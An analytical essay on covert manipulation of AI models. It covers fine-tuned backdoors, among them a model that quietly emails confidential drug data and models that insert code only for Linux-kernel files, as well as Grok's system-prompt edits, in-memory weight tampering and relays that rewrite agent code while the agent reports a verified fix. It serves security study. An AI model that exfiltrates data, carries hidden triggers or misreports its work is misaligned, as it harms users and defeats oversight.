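In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, described how she had backdoored an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. JavaScript programmers can write a multi-word name with capitals, as in "bottleCapPrice", or with underscores, as in "bottle_cap_price". She started with a harmless change, training a model to use underscores, and it kept using them after she explicitly told it to use capitals. She calls this very easy in a social media post, which the French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* translates.

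Then she planted what she calls a real backdoor. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

The underscores show that the fine-tuning overrode a clear instruction, and instructions are the main way customers control a model. If Marlow's IT department wrote "always follow secure coding practice" into the system prompt of such a model, it could not count on the sentence having any effect.

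Her ten examples are hardly comparable to the 250 documents. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model chooses every example and does the last round of training. An attacker who plants documents in the original training data has them mixed with billions of others and can't control the training that follows.

The press accounts omit most of the details needed to judge the result, including which models she used, how many programs she tested, how many of them were vulnerable, and whether the flaw depended on any condition. According to Digital Trends and the French article, the model consistently wrote vulnerable code. If it did so for everyone, this was not a backdoor in the sense used here, and a routine security scan of the code it wrote would have a good chance of finding the problem. The word "backdoor" doesn't show that the flaw was conditional, because security specialists also use it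 for a hole in a finished program. The experiment is therefore evidence that tampering is cheap and quick, but not that it can target a particular customer.

Her observation about size is the most surprising part, but it is hard to assess without figures. It does fit an earlier result, that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted most in the largest models. flyingpenguin notes this in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post that otherwise disputes much of what Paxton-Fear's employer says on the subject.

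### A good answer and a hidden email

A month earlier, Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, had built a model that steals data from a fictitious pharmaceutical company. He fine-tuned a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on his own desktop computer. The target condition was the topic of confidential drug-discovery data.

Kaplan shows one exchange in full. A researcher pastes in confidential measurements for a compound called NV-2209 and asks for help with the stability section of a report. Before replying, the model calls the assistant's email function to send the compound's name, the measurements and the project's name to an address that nobody typed. It then gives the researcher a short summary that recommends a further test before the review. The decision to do this quietly appears in the model's reasoning, which many chat programs do not display.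 The email function in the experiment was a dummy, so no message went out.

Here the damage comes from an action the model takes, whereas at Marlow it came from the slanted comparison itself. The action is easy to see in the outgoing mail but does not appear in the chat window, where the researcher reads the answer. Kaplan also concludes that companies should watch what a model does, since they cannot read its weights, and his employer sells software for this. The advice is sound for leaks but much less useful for biased recommendations, because when a model advises Marlow to buy from Corvo, the logs contain no entry that should not be there.

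Kaplan gives no success rate and warns visitors who try the model in their browser that it is deliberately weak. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) measured the effect for agents, models that carry out tasks by browsing the web or using other software. Developers often improve agents by fine-tuning them on recordings of earlier sessions. When as little as 2% of the recordings were poisoned, the agent leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. The backdoor also worked when the researchers fine-tuned an already altered model on clean recordings, so a company that downloads a model and trains it on its own clean data can still inherit a backdoor.

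In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports a similar demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which backdoored a seven-billion-parameter model for under $50. The demonstration used a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer. The agent handled requests normally unless they contained one trigger phrase, in which case it stole credentials. A customer's name, such as "Marlow Dairy", should in principle also work as the trigger. The attack would depend on the name appearing in something the agent reads, which is very likely in a company's own files.

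### Choosing the target

Well before chatbots became common, researchers showed that this kind of tampering can be targeted. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues attacked code completion, software that suggests the rest of a line while a programmer types. They added a few files to the model's training data, or fine-tuned the model on them directly, and it began to suggest insecure settings, such as a weak encryption mode. In the targeted version, the model was much more likely to make the insecure suggestion in files from a chosen project or developer.

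This early work comes closer to a plausible targeted deviation than most later work. The program suggested a real but insecure setting that runs without errors and that careless programmers choose on their own. A developer who accepted it would have no reason to suspect the tool, and a colleague who typed a similar line on another project would probably see the secure setting.

In PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an open-weight model, to give false answers to particular historical questions, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. SC Media reports that the altered model passed benchmarks and responded normally in most contexts. The question triggered the false answer, so anyone who asked about the chosen subject got it. PoisonGPT showed that a single fact can be changed while the model otherwise works normally, though a false historical fact is easy to look up.

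Synacktiv, a security company, used its own name as the trigger in a project on editing model weights. Its hypothetical attacker wants a model that writes insecure code whenever a programming request contains the word "Synacktiv". CrowdStrike could have reported on this kind of condition for its 13 named organisations but did not.

Patrik Mada's experiment, described for the security company AISLE, has the most detailed measurements of targeting. He fine-tuned five open-weight models from four companies in China, the United States and Canada, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. Each model was meant to repair security flaws in code correctly and, when the code came from the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), to add one line that prints the word "Hacked". The line is harmless and served only as a marker. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model, and the computing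 cost about $30.

Mada tested every model on the same 941 repair tasks.

| Code to repair | Tasks | Marker inserted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel, files seen in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel, files not seen in training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other operating systems | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

All five models had these scores, and every repair was correct. The original models never inserted the marker. The models recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style, and told it apart from other operating systems written in the same language, so nobody could find Mada's condition by searching for a word. The experiment adds to Schuster and colleagues' attack on chosen projects by showing that a modern model can recognise its target from many small signs, almost as a programmer would, and without a mistake in these tests.

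Perfect scores on 941 tasks don't rule out rare failures. No markers appeared in the 328 tasks outside the kernel, but the true rate there could still be about 0.9%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.009)^328). The 463 tasks on unseen kernel files came from only four files. All the tasks were security repairs, and Mada reports no general benchmark scores, so his claim that the models otherwise behaved normally is supported only for this type of work.

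Mada's claim that the change would pass review is weaker. He is right that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is gone would approve the repair. But kernel maintainers read every line of a change, and they would soon catch one that prints "Hacked". Mada writes that a real attacker could train a model to add complex flaws that are hard to identify, which may well be true, but he did not test it. He responsibly used a harmless marker to avoid publishing a weapon, so his experiment measures targeting but not whether the added code would look plausible to a reviewer.

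### From a demonstration to an attack

In all these demonstrations, the researchers ran the altered model themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get it onto someone else's computer. A flyingpenguin post points out that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents), so customers who use the developer's official release and check its hash avoid the altered copy. The post sees this as an advantage over rented models, which a provider can replace without telling anyone.

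The argument holds for official releases, but many people instead download versions compressed to fit a smaller computer, versions trained for a special task, or "abliterated" versions from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Each has a different hash from the original for a legitimate reason, so comparing hashes cannot show the customer whether someone has also tampered with the model. The security company HiddenLayer, quoted in SC Media, observes that consumers often trust usernames and star counts. Kaplan adds that anyone who can write files on the customer's machine can replace the model there without having to persuade the customer to download it.

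An attacker who wants to harm only Marlow could publish a useful model for everybody and wait. The thousands of other users would never trigger the backdoor, so they would get good answers and recommend the model. However, the attacker can't make Marlow download the model. This method also can't reach a dairy that rents its assistant from a large provider, unless the provider adopts the altered copy.

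The attacker has to choose the condition that triggers a backdoor in the weights before the model leaves their control, and that condition can depend only on what the model reads. The Linux kernel is an unusually convenient target because its code is public and extensive, and the models had very probably seen most of it in their original training. An attacker targeting Marlow has far less to work with. Marlow's name might appear in the system prompt or only in a letterhead, and it is also the name of an English town. To bias the choice of bottle caps, the attacker would have to guess that Marlow will ask an AI model to compare suppliers and that Corvo will be among them. If Marlow renames its assistant's files or moves the task to another model, the attacker cannot adjust the backdoor.

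An attacker working for Corvo could train a model to favour Corvo whenever the company appears in a comparison, without knowing any customers' names. This would be simpler, and probably more profitable, than slanting the model's advice to one dairy. But every buyer of bottle caps who used the model would then get the slanted advice.

There is no known confirmed case of someone altering a model's weights to target a named organisation. Semgrep, which has an incentive to present the danger as serious, wrote in July 2026 that there was "no public evidence" of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. Kaplan looked for proof that a state had supplied its developers with a ready-made backdoor and found none. Mada says this type of attack has already happened in the wild, but his example is PoisonGPT, which researchers made as a demonstration.

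Larger counts of dangerous models refer to files containing malicious code, which attacks the computer that opens the file, as a virus would, and may leave the model's answers unchanged. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the software company JFrog's finding that 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face contained such code. The finding shows that criminals use the site to distribute harmful files and that some people probably download them.

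The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than for ordinary software, because a successful attack of this kind would leave little to find. Kaplan offers a precedent from cryptography. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator designed by the National Security Agency. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could hold a secret number that let them predict its output. Evidence that this was more than a theoretical possibility appeared only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Kaplan concedes that the backdoor has not been definitively confirmed. The generator spread because a standards agency had endorsed it and products used it by default. A stranger's copy of a model on Hugging Face has no such backing, so the closer parallel is a backdoor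 in a developer's official release. In that case, a matching hash would only confirm that the customer had received the altered weights.

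## Changes inside a running AI service

Unlike the maker of a backdoored open-weight model, whoever controls a running service can change its answers at any time, see which account sent each request, and undo the change before anyone investigates. Marlow Dairy also could not verify the model by its hash, because the weights of a rented model never leave the provider's machines.

### What a service can change after training

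The system prompt is the easiest part to change because it is plain text. An edit needs no training and takes effect with the next request. Customers often cannot read the prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed no system prompts for their leading systems, and DeepSeek and Meta did not disclose those of their own hosted services.

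A provider also controls settings such as how long the model reasons, how much of the earlier conversation it keeps, and how it picks each word. These settings can differ between groups of users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, mentions an experiment that ran on Anthropic's servers for internal users only. A provider could use the same kind of switch to change the settings only for Marlow's account number, whether or not Marlow's name appeared in the context.

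Large services run many copies of a model, often in several versions, and a program called a load balancer decides which copy handles each request. Suppose it sends a share r of Marlow's requests to a different version, whose answers follow a distribution R. Marlow then receives answers from

Q = (1 − r)P + rR.

If r is small, most of Marlow's answers are exactly what they should be.

A server must load a copy of the model's weights into memory before it can answer anything. Altering that copy changes the model's answers but leaves the stored file and its hash the same.

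The provider's management can order any of these changes, a power that was at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An employee acting alone has to get round the company's checks, and an outsider has to break in first. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale. Companies at that level can handle routine attacks but remain exposed to advanced operations by states. The assessments concerned the theft of weights, which only requires reading them. An intruder who wants to slant the answers has to change the weights without disturbing the service.

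### Grok's system prompt in May 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to users of Elon Musk's social network X. On 13 May 2025 Musk shared a post claiming that several hundred white crosses in a South African video each stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports.

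At about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time, somebody edited Grok's system prompt. Grok began to bring up "white genocide", an unfounded claim about the killing of white South Africans, in replies on other subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions that drew these replies, including ones about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about violence against white farmers. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) says xAI made fixes the same day, and by Thursday 15 May the replies had been deleted and seemed to have stopped. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) says the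 episode lasted a few hours.

xAI explained itself late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the admission that someone had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

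The company did not name anyone. Some headlines use the phrase "rogue employee", which appears in a Grok reply quoted in CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*. Gizmodo suspects Musk but concedes it has no proof. Grok's replies conflict, so they don't show who was responsible. In some, it wrote that "my creators at xAI" had instructed it to accept the claim, but when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the idea, it answered no. It also generated a text of the supposed edit for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns that chatbots make such things up.

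People noticed the remarks because they had nothing to do with the questions, and because Grok made them in public, where users could compare them. Golbeck thought that somebody had hard-coded the response in a way that made it come up far more often than intended. If she is right, a better-worded edit would have altered only the answers to questions about South Africa, and readers might have taken those answers for one more opinion in a heated argument. The bookshop experiment and Mada's Linux models are good evidence against Gizmodo's claim that large language models are "incredibly difficult to manipulate with precision". The Grok edit was badly made, so it is weak evidence of how well someone else could do it.

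An earlier, narrower edit came in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Readers who did not know Grok's previous answers would have had little reason to object to the milder ones. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the answers were still softer in April, although xAI said the prompt was back to normal. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using other means, such as further fine-tuning. That is possible, but an ordinary model update could also have softened the answers.

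### An approved prompt and an unpublished line

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this may have been a side effect of the edit, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. However, xAI had made its fixes on 14 May, and the official prompt it published on 15 May also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The approved prompt explains the answer at least as well as the unauthorised edit does. Even if review stops employees from changing the prompt on their own, the company can still approve instructions that slant the answers.

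Publishing the prompts did not prevent the next incident either. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI updated what it called an upstream code path for the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks. The update was active for 16 hours, according to KION, and xAI blamed several instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand, so anyone relying on the public copy would have missed it.

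### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

The Grok edit lasted hours, but faults in Anthropic's service lasted weeks in the summer of 2025, even though many of its users were programmers who checked the model's work every day. Anthropic gives its account in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

On 5 August, the service began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. These servers gave worse answers. At first, the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to the load balancer on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished doing so on its own platform by 16 September.

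A second fault, which began on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code the model wrote had obvious syntax errors. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that caused it.

The remaining fault was much harder to detect. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service picks one at random, usually from among the more likely ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find these. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, contained an error that sometimes made the method drop the most likely token. A workaround had hidden the problem since December 2024, but engineers removed it on 26 August because they thought they had fixed the cause. Anthropic confirmed the fault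 in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

A dropped token can change an answer without making it look wrong. In Marlow's case, the unaltered model recommends Arden with probability 0.6, Corvo with 0.3 and Brisk with 0.1. If the recommendation depended on one token and the service dropped the most likely one, Arden's probability would be split proportionally between the others, giving Corvo 0.75 and Brisk 0.25. The buyer would then most likely read a fluent case for Corvo. The fault at Anthropic didn't favour any supplier, but somebody who controlled this step could choose which tokens to drop and for whom.

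### How many users the faults reached

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the misrouting had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting 0.8% of requests can affect this many people because each person makes many requests. If each request is misrouted independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of n requests is misrouted is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.008, this reaches 30% at about 45 requests, which a programmer can easily make in a few days.

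But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-up messages too. Some people were therefore affected repeatedly while their colleagues noticed nothing. Misrouting also peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so two companies using the same model at the same time could have had very different experiences.

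These are Anthropic's own figures, and no outsider has confirmed them. The company had some reason to understate the damage, but it also published unflattering details.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual negative feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not connect the jump with that day's change to the load balancer, which looked routine.

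Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. An example with invented figures illustrates the noise. Suppose the model normally gets 80% of a benchmark's questions right, but only 60% on a wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error from chance alone is about 1.8 points (√(0.8 × 0.2/500)). The benchmark would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to reach two standard errors. Even in the worst hour, the expected drop would be only 3.2 points, still less than two standard errors on 500 questions.

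To catch a routing error, a benchmark also has to run on the machines that customers use. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to develop tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly ones that nobody has reported, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. Customers have good reason to want such rules, but the rules also make a provider less likely to find a slanted answer that the customer has not noticed.

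### The same trouble in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect Anthropic's underlying service, which other companies' software calls directly.

| Change | Active | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Quicker but somewhat weaker answers |
| Earlier reasoning deleted after every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive work |
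| System prompt told the model to be brief | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic reduced the reasoning deliberately, and in its tests the change lowered intelligence slightly but greatly shortened waits. A message in the program explained the change. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic added reminders that they could change it. After customers complained, Anthropic called the reduction the wrong decision and reversed it. Fortune (2026) quotes the company rejecting the accusation that it had not been open with users.

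The service was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. A bug made it do this at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated differences made the bug hard to reproduce: an experiment for internal users, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

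The brevity instruction is the closest parallel to the Grok case. In both, somebody changed a few lines of text. Anthropic's instruction asked for at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. Engineers found the 3% drop, on one test, only when they removed the prompt's lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. The public saw the result of xAI's change within hours, but Anthropic needed a special investigation to measure the harm, even though it knew exactly what it had added. A customer who saw only the finished programs would have had even less evidence.

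### Weights changed in a server's memory

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how an intruder could alter a model while it was running. The attack took place on Nvidia's computing platform, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with Nvidia. Lyngaas (2026) reported the demonstration for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers*.

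The researchers changed a model's weights remotely, which greatly raised its estimate of the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

A data-centre server contains smaller computers that support the main one. A data processing unit (DPU) takes over jobs such as handling network traffic, and a baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage the server remotely. In the setup Eclypsium attacked, the DPU could read and write the server's memory directly. This access bypasses the main processor, so security programs running there may not detect it. An intruder who controls the DPU can change the model's weights in memory, and the whole attack takes less than a minute, according to the account on Scripps News.

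The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches a DPU or a BMC, and certain security settings must be off. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, stresses that an AI system depends on many hardware components, any of which could give an attacker access to the weights. There is some evidence that intruders can get that far. The researcher HD Moore disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026. Lyakhov, in *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, describes getting past the start-up protection of an Nvidia DPU and attacking the host server's memory from it. In 2019, Eclypsium found that malicious code in a BMC could survive when a cloud company passed a server from one customer to the next.

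None of this shows that the large AI providers leave the relevant settings off. CNN asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the research, but its article includes no reply from either.

Nvidia told CNN that it had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know about. It added that strong memory access protections block the attack. Eclypsium answered that such protections work only if a company configures and uses them properly, which is compatible with Nvidia's statement. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings at CNN's request, also called the attack fundamentally the same as others that use direct memory access, and saw no reason to doubt the results. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, described it as a fairly general way into modern infrastructure. So the attack used a known route into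 the server for a new purpose, pushing a model's answers in a chosen direction.

Eclypsium's attack goes considerably further than damaging the model. GPUHammer, a 2025 attack that corrupts a graphics processor's memory, cut one model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%, which any user would notice. In Banerjee and Aarne's terms, GPUHammer is sabotage and Eclypsium's attack is subversion.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a platform that checks AI servers for tampering and says leading cloud providers use it. The two outside experts reviewed the findings, which makes it less likely that the company exaggerated the technical part, but they did not repeat the experiment. It is harder to judge how subtle the change was, because CNN's article does not name the model, give the probabilities before and after, or report whether answers on other subjects stayed the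 same. A model whose answers had become more pessimistic about every possible war would be much easier to catch than one whose answers had changed only about Taiwan.

A doctor would object at once to the altered advice on chest pain, though the patient asking for it might not. An analyst would probably accept any probability of an invasion within the range of expert opinion, because experts disagree and nobody can look up the true figure. Analysts do act on such answers. CNN reports that in the spring of 2026 a US military analyst received a false answer from a chatbot that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, and American forces almost boarded the ship. There was no suggestion of tampering in that case, but a false answer caused by tampering would have looked much the same.

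### Singling out one customer

None of these incidents was a covert change aimed at one customer.

| Case | Deliberate? | Who was affected | Would the answers pass review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes, according to xAI | Anyone who asked the bot on X | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 | No, according to Anthropic | A varying share of users | Often, apart from stray characters and syntax errors |
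| Eclypsium, 2026 | Yes, as a demonstration | Users of the altered model | Taiwan probably, chest pain only with a layperson |

A provider would find it easiest to target a single organisation, because it already tells accounts apart to bill them. Its main obstacles are the employees who would have to know, the records they would leave, and the damage to its business if this became public. Anthropic states that it never intentionally degrades its models. A customer cannot confirm such a promise from the answers alone, and without attestation cannot even confirm which model produced them.

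An employee acting alone would need to get past review, which xAI says happened twice in four months. A change for one account would also attract far fewer complaints. Anthropic found its faults because many users complained, but still took weeks to distinguish their reports from the usual feedback. If only Marlow's answers had become worse, Anthropic would have received complaints from one dairy at most.

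An intruder who alters weights in memory would have difficulty limiting the effect to one organisation. Anthropic says its models are so large that it spreads each one over tens of chips or more, and its service has millions of users. The intruder would have to find the machines that answer Marlow and hope the load balancer keeps sending Marlow's requests to them, or build a trigger into the altered weights. The change should also vanish whenever a server reloads the weights from an intact file. Eclypsium says states such as China, Russia or the United States could use its methods against a particular AI user, but CNN describes no test in which other users of the same service kept getting normal answers. If a ministry rents its own servers to keep its data confidential, the intruder could avoid most of this work, because every altered answer would go to the ministry.

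## Relays that rewrite model responses

The operator of a relay knows which requests are Marlow Dairy's, because Marlow sends them under its own account. An intruder in a provider's data centre has to work out which machines handle Marlow's requests. The relay operator also sees each finished answer before Marlow does, and can read the supplier comparison before deciding whether to change it.

### Why companies use relays

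A relay gives a company one account and one key for models from many developers, and it can switch to another provider when the first one fails. It is often cheaper, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, also mention convenient payment and access to models unavailable in the user's region. OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*. Some companies run relay software such as LiteLLM on their own servers. Cheap resellers sell access through Chinese shopping sites such as Taobao.

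To add a relay, a developer changes one web address in a program's settings. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. A custom address was relevant to 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted one or let users supply their own key. The abstract says that roughly 88% of mainstream agents use this arrangement, which doesn't match 23 out of 25 (92%). The survey counted programs that support a relay and did not measure how many customers use one.

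### Two encrypted connections

Web encryption protects a message between two endpoints. With a relay, there are two separate encrypted connections, one from Marlow to the relay and one from the relay to the provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the relay decrypts whatever arrives on one connection and encrypts it again for the other, so it holds the whole exchange as readable text. Nobody has to break a cipher or forge a certificate, because Marlow itself set the relay as the destination for its requests.

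A request may pass through more than one relay. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about a study of the relay market, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a Taobao reseller. The reseller gets it from an aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter contacts the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but all four can read and change the traffic.

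Luo and colleagues divide a model's response into two parts, r = (x, c), where x is text for a person to read and c contains instructions for software to carry out, such as "replace this line in this file" or "run this command". An agent carries out c as soon as it arrives in a valid format. It does not check whether c came from model S, which the researchers write as auth_S(c) = 1. This hardly matters on a direct connection, because nobody between the provider and the agent can alter c. But a relay between them can replace c with an altered c′, and the agent will run c′ just as it would have run c.

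They call the missing check the response-path integrity gap. The gap exists even if the relay is honest, because the customer cannot confirm that it is. The relay must read Marlow's messages to forward them. Marlow agreed to this, and in practice it also allowed the relay to rewrite them.

The same reasoning applies to x. The provider may correctly draw an answer from P, and Marlow may still receive one from Q. Someone inspecting the provider's weights, servers and system prompt would find nothing wrong. A relay can also alter the request before it reaches the provider, for example by adding a sentence about Corvo's reliability. The model then writes the slanted comparison itself, as it would with a planted memory.

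### A repair that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues experiment mainly with software, where a researcher can test what an altered response does. They describe "False-Green Verification", in which a program passes its functional tests and the agent reports success, but the program has lost a security property that the model's original version had.

One of their examples is a repair to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Django "escapes" text that visitors enter by replacing characters a browser might read as code with harmless equivalents. If someone types a script into a comment box, other visitors' browsers display it as text instead of running it. The task was to fix a bug in a function that joins the items of a list. Claude Code, connected through a relay that the researchers controlled, produced a correct repair. The relay then changed one line so that a neighbouring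 function marked the text as safe instead of escaping it. All the unit tests passed, and Claude Code reported a verified fix. The same happened with all five models they tried.

The tests passed because a test suite checks a program only on chosen inputs. It runs the program on x₁, …, xₙ and compares the results with the expected ones. If f is the sound program, any other program g also passes as long as

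g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) for i = 1, …, n.

Escaping doesn't change the text "bottle caps", so the correct function and the altered one return the same result. They differ only when the text contains characters that a browser could read as code. A test would have to pass such text through the function to reveal the difference, and a developer who has just repaired list-joining has little reason to write one. Passing tests are good evidence that the list now joins properly, but very little evidence that the function escapes text correctly if nobody tested for that.

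A person who reads the change might do better than automated tests. The altered line is visible in the code, and a Django maintainer would probably ask why a function for escaping text no longer escapes it, or why a repair to list-joining changes that function at all. Luo and colleagues write that no signal a developer routinely inspects, including the list of changed lines, reveals the substitution, but they did not ask any developers to review the code. They also concede that a program that inspects the edits directly can catch some of them. Their evidence that the substitution goes unnoticed is therefore strong for automated tests but much weaker for human review.

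### The benchmark results

The researchers repeated the attack on a larger scale with two collections of programming tasks. From the benchmark SWE-bench, they used 18 real Django issues, 12 of which allowed a suitable change, which gave 60 cases across five models. From the second collection, APPS, they used 100 problems per model.

| | Django repairs | APPS problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the tests, unaltered | about 60% | 65.4% |
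| Passed the tests, altered | 51.7% | 62.4% |
| Lost the security property | 69.0% of altered cases | 99.7% of altered solutions that passed the tests |

The two figures in the bottom row have different denominators. The Django figure, 69.0%, includes programs that failed their tests, which a developer would have sent back. Luo and colleagues do not report how many Django programs both passed the tests and lost the property, but the share must lie between 20.7% (69.0 + 51.7 − 100) and 51.7%. On APPS the share can be calculated exactly, as 0.997 × 0.624, or about 62% of all problems.

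The 99.7% is not very surprising, because whoever rewrites the code can insert anything. It is more informative that the altered APPS solutions passed their tests almost as often as the unaltered ones. The Django sample is small, and the researchers ran each case only once. Even without tampering, 10.5% of the Django repairs failed the security check.

Tampering also worked outside programming. On Agent Security Bench, which has agents in ten professional roles, the altered responses redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks. Direct prompt injection, where the attacker's text has to persuade the model, succeeded in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the relay makes its change after the model has answered. Training a model to resist manipulation therefore gives no protection against such a change. On AgentDojo, another benchmark for agents,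 the user's own task still succeeded only about half the time under the attack, so many users would have noticed a problem.

Filters that look for suspicious content caught few of the changes to code. The best one, which measures how unusual text is to a language model, flagged 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the Django ones at a 5% false alarm rate. Such a filter has little to detect in valid, ordinary-looking code, and it has no information about who wrote it. Model Equality Testing, the statistical comparison of samples, did better, finding a difference in 54.2% of runs at a 5% significance level. The researchers count this as a failure of detection, but it is far more than the 5% expected by chance. A customer with a trusted reference and enough samples could therefore learn that something had changed, but not which answer.

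### What coding agents carry out

Fu and colleagues tested whether four popular coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would stop a harmful action inserted by a relay. They ran the agents on three real repair tasks and inserted one of 400 prepared harmful actions in each run. The agents blocked none of them, even in their more cautious settings. Claude Code is supposed to only read files in its planning mode, but that restriction is an instruction to the model, and the relay's action arrives after the model has finished. Some agents can ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same relay.

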